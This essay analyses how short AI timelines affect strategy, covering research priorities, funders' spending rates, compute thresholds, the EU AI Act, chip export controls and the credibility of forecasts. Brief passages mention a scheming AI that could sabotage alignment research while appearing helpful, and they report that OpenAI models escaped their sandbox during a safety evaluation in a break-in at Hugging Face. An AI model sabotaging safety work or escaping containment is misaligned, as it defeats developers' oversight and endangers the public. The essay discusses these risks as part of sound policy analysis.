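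Transfer can also be negative. Another reader replied to the commenter that AI companies use the prospect of early arrival to justify moving to the front of the field and then push it forward. If this kind of early-focused work does a fifth of a unit of harm when AI would otherwise arrive late, and the other assumptions stay the same, the growth model's break-even probability rises to about 31%. That figure may be too low, because a company that speeds up AI also makes late arrival less likely.

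## What short timelines make urgent

If transformative AI may arrive within a few years, hurrying helps people who want it to go well only with work they can finish in time. Some of that work may still be better left until later.

### Which work should come first

In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Toby Ord considered when people should work on reducing risks to humanity's survival. He described one effect that favours working later and four that favour working sooner.

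*Nearsightedness* favours working later, because people see a distant problem less clearly than a close one. Ord imagines someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may then discover that another risk was bigger, that she had worked on the wrong part of the AI problem, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Later researchers may also have tools that make the same work easier.

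*Course setting* means finding out whether an effort is heading in the right direction. For example, a movement might be training specialists in one risk when it should be training people who can work on several, and it will waste fewer years if it notices this early.

*Self-improvement* is also more valuable the earlier it happens. A degree is worth more at the start of a career than near the end because the graduate can use it for longer. Similarly, the sooner an organisation becomes more efficient or less likely to collapse, the longer it benefits.

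*Growth* means using labour now to have more of it later. Money invested in the stock market might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades. Recruiting can do better, because recruits bring in others. Ord thought an extra hour of recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of later work, but he warned that a movement that grows too quickly may lose its values or fall apart.

The last effect is *serial depth*. Some research has stages that cannot overlap, just as builders have to finish one storey of a skyscraper before they start the next. Such research may have to start early, however many people join later. Ord was least sure about this effect because the business examples he knew of suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

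He guessed that research on a specific risk might be worth less than a tenth as much if done now rather than later, while early work on growth or course setting might be worth ten times as much. He therefore recommended putting more effort into course setting, self-improvement and growth for the next decade, and more into research on specific risks in the decades after. He made an exception for early research that shows whether a risk is credible, attracts academics or helps a movement recruit.

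This advice depended on a long timeline. Ord cited a survey of 174 experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading AI researchers. He therefore expected most of the risk to be 25 to 35 years away. His own median date for transformative AI is now 2038, about 12 years away.

The table shows how a nearer arrival date weakens the case for his early priorities. It assumes that the effort a recruiter brings in grows by 20% a year, and that people do no other useful work while planning or studying.

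| Years until transformative AI | Hours of later work from one hour of recruiting | Productivity gain needed to justify six months of planning | Productivity gain needed to justify a one-year course |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 95 | 2% | 4% |
| 12 | 9 | 4% | 9% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 11% | 25% |
| 2 | 1.4 | 33% | 100% |

With 25 years left, six months of planning uses up a fiftieth of the time, so it is worth doing if it makes the rest of the work at least 2% more productive. With two years left, the same planning has to make the remaining 18 months at least a third more productive.

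A nearer date also makes nearsightedness less of a problem, since people can better predict what the AI will be like. So on a two-year timeline, Ord's advice reverses and most people should do direct work. On a 12-year timeline, there is still a good case for recruiting, although one recruit matters less if the whole field is growing just as fast, as in Cotton-Barratt's growth model.

Research whose stages must be done in order becomes more urgent as timelines shorten, until there is too little time left to finish it. A programme with six one-year stages can start as late as 19 years from now if transformative AI is 25 years away, but it has to start within six years if AI is 12 years away. If AI is five years away, the programme can't be finished before it arrives.

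It is still a matter of opinion whether people should have followed Ord's advice more closely. When the Effective Altruism Forum promoted the essay again in 2026, one reader replied that the movement was still short of talent and power and had several times in the past decade drained people and money from efforts that were growing well.

### How much a slow project loses

Ord's 2026 essay for Forethought shows that a project needing several years can lose much less value to a short timeline than people often assume when they argue for dropping it. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real impact, counting planning, writing, the wait for the publisher and a year or more for readers to act on it. He gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving sooner. If the book would be useless in that case, its expected value is still 80% of what it would be with no deadline.

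The author should therefore still write the book if it would do at least 1.25 times as much good as the best quick project. Under Kokotajlo's early-2026 median of 2030, the book keeps about half its value, so it would have to do about twice as much good as the quick project. Under the November forecast by Lifland and colleagues, even a project that finishes at the end of 2027 keeps only 35–65% of its value, unless someone deliberately slows development.

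Ord faced this choice himself when he hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his book on risks to humanity's survival, because he thought AGI might be too close. He now considers it one of the best things he has done, since many people who work on those risks tell him it inspired them. Giving What We Can, the charity pledge organisation he and MacAskill founded in 2009, took 17 years to pass 10,000 members. Ord picked both examples from his own successes, so they show that slow projects can succeed, but not how often they do.

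The 80% figure is a little high. It is calculated as if the book had all its effect at the end of the fifth year, but most books keep influencing people for years. If the benefits were spread evenly over years five to ten, and Ord's probability rose steadily between his five-year figure and his median, the book would keep about 70% of its value.

Ord adds that AI safety is neglected now, which favours quick direct work, and that this can matter more than the risk of finishing too late. If direct work today counts for three times as much as it will in five years, the book has to be 3.75 times as good as the quick project. Overall, he guesses that someone whose best option needs five to ten years should stick with it in about half of cases.

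Once she has chosen a slow project, she should start it quickly. Delaying a five-year project by a year reduces its value by about 5% on Ord's forecast and about 13% on Kokotajlo's. Short timelines make slow projects less attractive, but they also increase the loss from delaying those still worth doing.

### How fast to spend

A funder can invest money and have more of it later, so it needs to decide what share to spend each year. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a model to find the best share.

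In their model, one funder controls all the money set aside for AI safety, about $4 billion. It can spend on research or on influence over AI companies and governments, and it invests the rest. Each kind of spending adds to a stock. The research stock includes technical knowledge, trained researchers and safe models. It loses value slowly, whereas influence loses half its value in less than three years, for example when the companies the funder has cultivated fall behind. Influence also becomes more expensive as other groups compete for it.

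The two stocks together determine preparedness, *S*. If AGI arrives in a given year, the chance of success is

*Q* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*l*(*S* − *S*<sub>0</sub>)</sup>),

where *S*<sub>0</sub> is the preparedness that gives an even chance and *l* sets how steep the curve is. The curve is S-shaped. When preparedness is very low, extra money barely changes the chance of success. It does the most good in the middle, and near the top there is little left to gain. The best schedule maximises the average of *Q* over all possible arrival dates, weighted by their probabilities, with a 2% annual discount for other catastrophes and anything else that might make the work useless.

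| Median date for AGI | Easy problem | Medium problem | Hard problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% a year | 30% a year | 35% a year |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5–6.5% |

The table gives the best average spending rate up to 2030. If AGI had arrived in 2022, the chance of success would have been 25% for the easy problem, 10% for the medium one and 4% for the hard one.

Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were then spending at most 3% a year. With a median arrival date of 2030 and a problem of medium difficulty, the best spending schedule made success 39% more likely than spending 4% a year indefinitely. With a median of 2050 and a hard problem, the improvement was less than 2%. So choosing the right rate matters much more to a funder with a short timeline.

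Applying the table today means comparing years remaining rather than calendar dates. The 2030 median was eight years away when Cook and Corlouer wrote, and the 2040 median was 18. Ord's current median is 12 years away, which falls between the first two rows.

The high rates are also less drastic than they sound, because the model assumes that unspent money initially grows by 20% a year. A funder who spends 25% a year would shrink its fund by only about 5% a year. Cook and Corlouer based that growth on the wealth of donors in effective altruism, and more than half of that wealth belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed a few weeks later. When they assumed slower growth, the best spending rate fell but stayed above the growth rate.

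### Why another model spends much less

In an earlier model by the researcher Michael Dickens, funders should also spend faster when timelines are shorter, but the best rate never exceeds 5% a year. If the median timeline is one decade, the best rate is 5% a year for the first decade and 1–2% afterwards. If the median arrival date is 2050, the rate peaks at about 3%. If the median is a century away, the funder should spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year.

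Much of the difference comes from what the funder in each model values. Cook and Corlouer's funder cares only about making AGI go well, so it has no use for money afterwards. Dickens's funder also values any money left once safe AI exists. In an earlier draft, Dickens gave leftover money no value, and the funder spent a much larger share of its money each decade, sometimes all of it at once.

They also disagree about how easily money turns into research. Dickens lets the funder buy any amount of research instantly, so the funder loses little by saving for a late burst of spending. In Cook and Corlouer's model, a year's research output is proportional to that year's spending raised to the power 0.3. Spending 100 units in one year produces about 4 units of research, while spending 10 units a year for ten years produces about 20. A funder in this model has to start early because one large payment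 later can't make up for the lost years.

This second assumption seems closer to the truth for human research, because researchers take time to train. It is harder to say whether leftover money should count. A donor who also cares about poverty or animal welfare has good reason to keep some, but a fund set up solely to prevent an AI catastrophe does not.

In a later extension, Cook and Corlouer let nearly all the inputs vary at random, including the growth rate. The best fixed spending rate was 4–6% a year. If the spending rate could change in 2030, the best plan was about 8% until then and 6% afterwards. These results come from few samples, but they are much closer to Dickens's. So spending 25–35% a year suits a funder who is confident in a short timeline and in the rest of Cook and Corlouer's assumptions, but probably not one who is unsure about all of them.

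### The value of money kept for an alarm

The rates in the table apply to the case where nobody gets a clear warning just before AGI arrives. Cook and Corlouer also modeled a "fire alarm", after which the funder knows the arrival date and can spend some of its savings. The expected chance of success was 36% higher than with no alarm if the funder spent 10% of its money over six months, and 56% higher if it spent 20% over a year.

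In the model, the prospect of an alarm raised the best spending rate before the alarm, probably because last-minute spending achieves more when the funder already has research and influence to build on.

The economist Philip Trammell found a mistake in this part of the model. Cook and Corlouer wanted research money to achieve less after the alarm, so they lowered the exponent on spending from 0.3 to 0.05, but the effect depends on the units. If the funder spends $100 million and the model counts it as 100 million-dollar units, the lower exponent cuts research output from about 4.0 to 1.3. If the model counts the same sum as 0.1 billion-dollar units, the lower exponent raises output from 0.50 to 0.89. Cook replied that the main results assume no spending after an alarm, and that the change still has the intended effect when the model counts in millions. The table above is therefore unaffected,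 but the 36% and 56% gains still depend on an arbitrary choice of unit. They suggest that a usable alarm would be valuable but don't reliably measure how valuable.

Trammell's larger objection is to the assumption of a single funder. A funder who controls only part of the money has to consider what the others will do and how they will react, which makes this a problem in game theory.

Suppose a large AI safety funder has $90 million, a small donor has $10 million, and the donor thinks the two should spend a combined $15 million this year. The donor should spend nothing if the large funder is going to spend $27 million, but everything if the large funder is going to spend $4.5 million, even though the donor's timeline is the same in both cases. Cook thought AI safety funders' goals were similar enough to treat them as a single funder, but Trammell's models, which treat them as players in a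 game, lead to different conclusions.

### What has changed by late 2026

Funders have since sped up their spending considerably. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the foundation, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. It took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute to bring leading mathematicians into AI safety.

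Other funders are growing too. The estimates in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a list of the main funders, add up to about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026, although these totals count some money twice.

Coefficient Giving says it is moving quickly partly because of short timelines and partly because it expects much more money to arrive. It argues that a dollar organisations receive today is worth more than a dollar in two years, because they need time to hire and plan. A larger field would also be able to use the new money better.

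More charitable money may be on its way. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. According to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, the company has pledged 5% of its shares and its seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) cites an estimate that the Anthropic and OpenAI listings together could create $370 billion in charitable assets. Spending 10% of that each year would provide nearly $40 billion annually for all causes, but nobody knows how much will go to AI safety, or when.

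Donors now face the game that Trammell described. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity group SecureBio, set off a discussion among effective altruists by asking how those billions would affect smaller donors. If a charity will soon have plenty of money, a gift that lets it hire a year earlier may do far more good than the same gift later. This is a reason for a small donor to give now even if she expects transformative AI to be a long way off.

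She might hesitate if the windfall is unreliable. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person he consulted thought the chance was at least 10%. Many AI safety donors hold much of their wealth in AI, so a crash would reduce funding across the whole field. It would probably also mean slower AI progress, so funders would have the least money in the scenario where they had the most time to use it. A funder who wants to be ready for late arrival therefore has reason to sell some of its AI shares, whether or not it spends the proceeds immediately.

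Coefficient Giving says that its own staff time is now the main obstacle to doing more, and that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. If timelines are short, recruiting a few people who can assess grants or run teams may therefore be more urgent than raising another billion dollars.

### Spending computing power early

An AI company also has to decide how much computing power to devote to safety, and when. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its computing power between making AI more capable, making it safer and serving customers. In the model, a regulator limits how much service the customers can lose and how long any new capability can be delayed.

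In this model, safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the danger later, so doing much of it early helps. If developing AI at full speed has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe, diverting computing power from customers to early safety research reduces that chance to 51%. If the chance at full speed is 25%, the same strategy reduces it to 14%. These results come from a simulation with assumed costs and benefits, so they are better evidence about when to do safety research than about how much risk it would remove.

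Gan also considers a laboratory that sets aside a fixed share of its computing power before it knows how well safety research works. Under the rules Gan tested, the laboratory gains little by waiting to find out, unless the safety research also makes AI more capable. A laboratory that expects a short and dangerous period of rapid progress can reserve the computing power now and choose the experiments later.

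### Leaving work to later AI

The case for putting off some work is now stronger. If AI can soon do research cheaply, a question that would take people years to answer today may take a future system only an afternoon.

Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* describes an experiment from April 2026 in which nine AI agents looked for a better way to train a chat model. Their best method scored 0.97 on a scale where 1 meant matching a model trained on the correct answers. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. At that price, $1 million would buy about 45,000 agent-hours.

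In August, Anthropic reported a broader test on ten known alignment failures, such as deception. The agents had to reduce each failure without making the model less capable, and 28 experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to try the same task. The agents' best methods beat the researchers' methods. *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the safety gap and the researchers closed 20%. The agents' best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results.

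The people might have done better if they'd had more than a day. But the result is strong evidence that AI can take over a kind of safety research that used to need experts, at least where a benchmark shows whether a method works. It is weaker evidence about problems that nobody knows how to measure, such as whether a highly capable system would turn against its developers if it had the chance.

Some AI strategy researchers expect AI to increase the capacity for strategic research a hundredfold, perhaps in about five years, though they think it could take anywhere from 1.5 to 15. Work done before then would add very little to the eventual total, so they recommend concentrating on questions whose answers people will need sooner. These include how early AI will affect institutions, whether it will help anyone seize power, and which early choices will be hard to reverse. They would leave most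 work on how to divide up distant galaxies, or on laws for living alongside superintelligence, to people who have better AI to help them. They suggest making a brief first attempt at these questions too, in case that better AI doesn't arrive.

This is Ord's nearsightedness argument, except that the later tool is much more powerful. It also implies, unexpectedly, that the sooner useful research AI arrives, the more questions people can leave until then. People lose little by waiting two years for AI that can answer a question, but they lose a great deal by waiting 30.

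How much work to leave for later AI depends on how reliable its help will be. Suppose there is a 50% chance that later AI does a hundred times as much work on a question as people could do now, and a 50% chance that it does nothing. If the value of extra work is inversely proportional to the total work done, work today keeps about half its value. If the chance of help is 90%, work today keeps about a tenth. One reader who made this calculation thought it was hard to be more than 90% sure of timely help, because AI might improve at engineering long before it improves at philosophy, or companies might keep their best systems to themselves. People's projects often differ in value by more than a factor of two, so a 50% chance of help is a weak reason to switch projects.

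### What cannot wait for better AI

Some work has to happen before advanced AI arrives to help. Building laboratories to detect new diseases takes time however clever the plans are, and so does assembling a political coalition. Collecting data on slow processes also takes time. AI may one day analyse 20 years of records on how people age, but someone has to spend 20 years collecting them first.

Methods for checking AI's research are even more urgent. *Can we safely automate alignment research* considers how people could evaluate this research by examining either the results or how the AI produced them. AI can help test and improve these methods, but a scheming AI, one that hides its real aims from its developers, could sabotage the research while appearing to help. If people can't tell good safety research from bad by the time AI can produce it in bulk, more of it may only give them false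 confidence.

Unfinished research may also be more useful than it seems. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that a half-developed theory can still direct a later AI towards promising research, even if people alone would need decades to finish the theory. Without such theories, people would have to rely more on the AI's judgement about what to study.

One reader of that essay objected that short timelines still cut the usefulness of such research by a factor of about ten, because it takes time away from controlling the systems that are about to arrive. Another pointed out that the theory helps only if somebody tells the AI to work on it, which may depend on the leaders of AI companies. He also suggested postponing engineering-heavy projects, because AI will probably make engineering easy before it makes good research judgement easy. That seems sensible, and the Anthropic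 results support it.

The prospect of cheap AI researchers also strengthens the case for saving. In Forethought's discussion *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), MacAskill and Taylor consider why philanthropists might buy AI labour during an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement. Cook and Corlouer had assumed that money would buy very little research in the final months because few people would have the necessary skills and access. If a funder can instead hire thousands of capable AI researchers at $22 an hour, it should save more for that period than Cook and Corlouer's model implies.

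But the money will be useful only if someone is willing to sell AI labour. In a race to build better AI, the leading companies might use nearly all their computing power for their own research and offer outsiders only weaker systems. A funder who plans to buy AI labour later therefore urgently needs to secure access to the best systems and computing power now, before the companies have a better use for them.

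## The cost of fixing on one path too soon

If transformative AI is a decade or more away, a government that settles the details of its AI policy now will probably settle them for the wrong technology. Ord, in an essay for Forethought, adds that public opinion may also have changed by 2035. AI could have pushed unemployment above 10% by then, and voters might demand rules that no legislature would consider today. He advises people who take long timelines seriously to rely less on plans tailored to the present and to be more open to plans that could not work yet.

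### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, who taught technology policy at Aston University, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

One of his examples was lead in petrol. Oil companies began adding it in the 1920s to stop engines from knocking. Carmakers then designed engines that needed the better fuel, and refiners planned their equipment to produce it. When governments acted on the evidence that lead was poisoning people, they had to change the cars and the refineries as well as the fuel. The United States began reducing lead in petrol in the 1970s and did not ban it for road vehicles until 1996.

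If transformative AI is far off, the bigger worry is acting in ignorance, because most of what people will learn about it still lies ahead. Early laws, like early research, can be wasted because it is hard to foresee what will be needed. But companies, schools and armies are building their routines around the AI they already have, so changing course gets harder with time, no matter when transformative AI arrives.

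Some AI policy is now old enough to show how early commitments fare.

### Thresholds for training compute

Legislators who want to regulate the most capable AI models need a way to identify them, preferably before anyone has built them. Many settled on *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers can count it, and for years the models trained with more of it were also more capable.

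In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about five times the usual outside estimate for GPT-4. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released a month later, was the first model above that threshold. California used the same number in SB 53, its law on the most advanced models, which took effect in January 2026. Under the European Union's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer has extra duties.

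These numbers rested on the assumption, which Anthropic shared, that the best models would keep getting bigger. Willison (2025) reposted a note whose writer said Anthropic had told him that Sonnet 3.7 had not reached 10²⁶ but that future models would be much bigger.

Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ operations in training, including some that set new performance records. A commenter on LessWrong suggested that Anthropic's largest models had probably used more. Still, within three years of being set, a threshold meant to cover the most capable models was missing many of those from one leading company.

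Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says the growth of training runs stalled because companies ran short of chips and researchers found more efficient ways to turn computing power into performance. It also describes arguments that the stall is temporary. If growth resumes, a fixed compute threshold could soon cover too many models instead of too few. Epoch AI's projection, which extrapolated the earlier trend, put around 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP within a few years of Grok-3.

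Better algorithms also raise the level of capability that a fixed compute threshold represents. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of language performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, performance that took 10²⁶ operations in October 2023 would take about 4 × 10²⁴ now. Their uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months gives a figure between 5 × 10²³ and 1.5 × 10²⁵.

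Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, says the company has recommended since June that the threshold be lowered from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOPs, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he thinks it trains models more efficiently. If the eight-month estimate still holds, a tenfold cut makes up for only about 27 months of progress, so 10²⁵ would already be too high to match what 10²⁶ meant in 2023.

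Revising the threshold also reopens the argument over who should bear the burden. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, thinks the lower threshold would burden small developers and help the large laboratories. He says it is about a hundredth of the compute that leading models use. Anthropic's disclosure makes that comparison doubtful, at least for Claude. California protects small companies without relying on compute, by giving developers that earn less than $500 million lighter transparency duties, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

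Lowering the law's 10²⁶ compute line would not have made OpenAI report the July break-in at Hugging Face. McCandlish blames that line for the law not covering the break-in, but other evidence suggests the cause was the law's threshold of harm. The San Francisco news site Mission Local found that state officials told an August hearing the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, and the officials meant the threshold of harm. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that developers have to report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes safety evaluations like the one OpenAI was running. While considering the bill, legislators had narrowed several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

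Replacing compute with another measure may not solve the problem. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, which measures how well a model predicts text before its developers train it further for particular skills. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, answers that this loss doesn't capture anything a model learns in that later training. On Anthropic's internal index of ability, three Claude models with nearly identical loss scored 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss alone might therefore lead developers to do more of the later training, which Kaplan thinks could bring its own dangers.

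Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support such a limit as one measure among several but warn that developers could game it. They say a company could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. That model would predict ordinary text badly, so its perplexity would make it look weaker than it was.

California can change its threshold of 10²⁶ operations with another statute, but a treaty would be harder to amend. The LessWrong user backslashN (2026) worries in *backslashN's Shortform* that most proposed international agreements on AI depend on inspectors watching large clusters of chips. One such plan would let researchers publish better algorithms on the assumption that inspectors were watching every cluster big enough to exploit them. If a dangerous model needs fewer than 10²⁶ operations, some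 clusters that could train it may be too small for inspectors to watch.

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems by use. It banned a few uses and set detailed requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as choosing whom to hire. This approach suits a product with one purpose, but nineteen months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which people could use for almost anything.

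The Act was still a draft, so legislators could adapt it. European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, describes how Parliament and the member states added a chapter on general-purpose models. The EU published the finished Act in July 2024, more than three years after the proposal. If it had legislated in 18 months, it would have passed the law without that chapter, shortly before needing it.

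The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the technical standards for complying with them were not ready. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, and Parliament adopted it the following June. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the delay is now law.

| Duties under the AI Act | Original start | Start as of late 2026 |
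|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Telling people they are dealing with AI | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The revision took legislators about seven months, which is quick for the EU, and it probably cost companies little. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports the Commission's estimate that compliance costs €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems. Companies still have to pay this amount, but at an interest rate of 5%, paying it 16 months later saves roughly €1,500 to €2,500. A company that prepared for the original date therefore lost only about that much.

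The people the duties protect lost more, since they will wait another 16 months. The November forecast by Lifland and colleagues gives a 35–65% chance that AI better than the top experts will exist by the end of the month in which the hiring rules take effect. Ord would put the chance of transformative AI by then at under one in ten, so the delay looks much less serious on his forecast.

Commentators disagree about whether the revision fixed anything. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that Brussels has only delayed the problem. The basic list of eight high-risk areas and the duties attached to it did survive. But the Omnibus also simplified the duties of smaller organisations and restricted AI-generated sexual images of children and of people who have not consented (ALFIE, *EU AI Act implementation*). Few people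 in 2021 were thinking about cheap tools for making such images.

The Act therefore only partly supports the argument against early commitment. The 2021 proposal left out the most important AI product of the following five years, but its approach of regulating uses has lasted. Legislators had to change most the parts that relied on their assumptions about AI products and about how fast others could write the standards.

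### Export controls on chips

On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said that the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies.

Ord thinks the US chip export controls may turn out badly if timelines are long. They gave China a reason to build its own chip industry, and by 2035 it will have had 13 years to get good at making chips. He says the White House considered this danger when drafting the controls but was focused on shorter timelines.

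Good evidence suggests that the export controls have hurt Chinese AI developers. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Nvidia was selling millions of AI chips when Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make at most 200,000 that year.

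There is also evidence for Ord's worry. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% and that the controls had spurred its Chinese rivals. He had an obvious interest in saying so. Stronger evidence came after the United States relaxed the controls that summer and let Nvidia resume sales of a weaker chip, the H20. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it, which showed that relaxing the controls had not made the Chinese government willing to depend on American chips again.

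It is hard to say how much of this the controls caused. China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014 and adopted ambitious self-sufficiency targets the next year, well before the controls. It would have tried to catch up anyway, though perhaps with less urgency and fewer captive customers.

The details of the controls became outdated much faster than the policy. The 2022 rule covered chips that combined high speed with a fast connection to other chips. Nvidia promptly designed the H800 for the Chinese market, with a slower connection. DeepSeek used 2,048 of them to train the model behind its breakthrough in early 2025. The Commerce Department dropped the connection test in October 2023, and Nvidia then designed the H20. When the government restricted the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for chips it could no longer sell. The government reversed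 that decision within months.

Whether to keep the controls depends heavily on when transformative AI arrives. Suppose, for illustration, that they do 10 units of good if it arrives by early 2031, because the United States is then further ahead, and some amount of harm if it arrives later, because China then has a stronger industry of its own. Ord gives early arrival a one-in-five chance, so on his estimate the controls are worth keeping only if the later harm is less than 2.5 units. Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 makes the two cases about equally likely, which raises that limit to about 10 units. The controls might do good in both cases if China never catches up. But an official who expects early arrival and one who expects late arrival could read the same evidence about Huawei and reasonably disagree about what to do.

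### When a warning seems to have been false

People who commit to a date can lose credibility even if no government acts on it. In his interview with AI Impacts, Robin Hanson worried that early alarms would leave the public unwilling to believe later ones. Ord fears the same about *AI 2027* and expects some people to treat the whole subject as discredited if 2027 passes quietly. He warns that by 2035, those who work on catastrophic risks from AI could have lost much of their influence this way.

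A forecaster who gives only the most likely year can lose credibility even if the full forecast is right. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, but his forecast implied a 73% chance that a minister told only that year would later think him wrong.

The best-known forecast dates have not passed yet, so there is little direct evidence of how the public or officials will react, though there are hints. In August 2025 Sacks, then still advising the president, declared that "doomer narratives were wrong" because AI had not taken off as rapidly as some had predicted. In January 2026 the *Guardian* described the later median forecasts from Kokotajlo's group as a delay in AI's possible destruction of humanity. By November the group had moved its forecasts earlier again. These changes make it harder for an outsider to know what to believe, even if each was a reasonable response to the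 evidence.

California's experience suggests the opposite. In 2024 eight members of Congress wrote to Governor Newsom about SB 1047, a bill he later vetoed, calling the concerns behind it "hypothetical". Some people in the industry called them science fiction. After the Hugging Face break-in, Scott Wiener, the bill's author, told Mission Local that his critics had been wrong. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked the state to strengthen SB 53, a law it had also opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development.

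In this case, people who had seemed alarmist for two years regained credibility once something went wrong, though they had warned about a kind of danger without saying when it would come. Not everyone changed their mind. Two of the eight members, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, said they did not regret opposing the bill, and President Trump was still calling fears of AI a hoax in September.

Whether a loud warning is worth the risk depends on how likely early arrival is. Suppose an adviser can sound the alarm now or speak cautiously. If she sounds the alarm, there is a 60% chance that the government prepares for early arrival, but if AI doesn't arrive early, there is only a 40% chance that the government heeds her next warning. If she speaks cautiously, those chances are 20% and 60%. Sounding the alarm then makes the government more likely to be ready in time only if the probability of early arrival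 is above one in three. Ord puts that probability at one in five and Kokotajlo puts it at one in two, so sounding the alarm would help on Kokotajlo's estimate but not on Ord's.

She might do better to give her actual estimate, a one-in-five chance within five years. If nothing happens in that time, she will not have been wrong. However, a probability is less likely than a date to prompt a busy minister to act, and some ministers will treat it as zero.

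### Waiting also settles things

One objection is that a government can't keep its options open by making no rules, because companies and their customers will make their own arrangements, which the government will later have to undo.

The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which a group of academics published in June 2025 at Newsom's request, uses history to argue that fixing on one path too soon is costly. Its most useful example is the early internet. Engineers designed the network for a fairly small group of users who mostly trusted one another, and left much of its security for later. Companies and governments then built on that design, which lasted without any law requiring it, and they are still paying to protect a system that would have been cheaper to secure at the start.

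The report also draws on tobacco and fossil fuels, where companies knew more about the harm than the public did. Researchers published strong evidence linking smoking to lung cancer in 1950. American states reached their main settlement with the tobacco companies in 1998, for $206 billion over 25 years. By then tens of millions of people had been smoking for years, and many others made their living from tobacco.

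These examples all concern governments that acted too late, so they can't show how often governments act too early. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 is an example of acting too early. It limited steam-driven road vehicles to 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns, and required someone to walk ahead of them with a red flag. Parliament did not free light motor vehicles from such rules until 1896, by which time French and German firms led the new car industry. The Act can't have helped British firms compete, though it may not have been the main reason they were behind.

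Waiting has already ruled out some options in AI policy. Wiener says it is too late to contain open models because anyone can download countless of them. A later law can restrict new releases, but it can't delete the copies that people already have.

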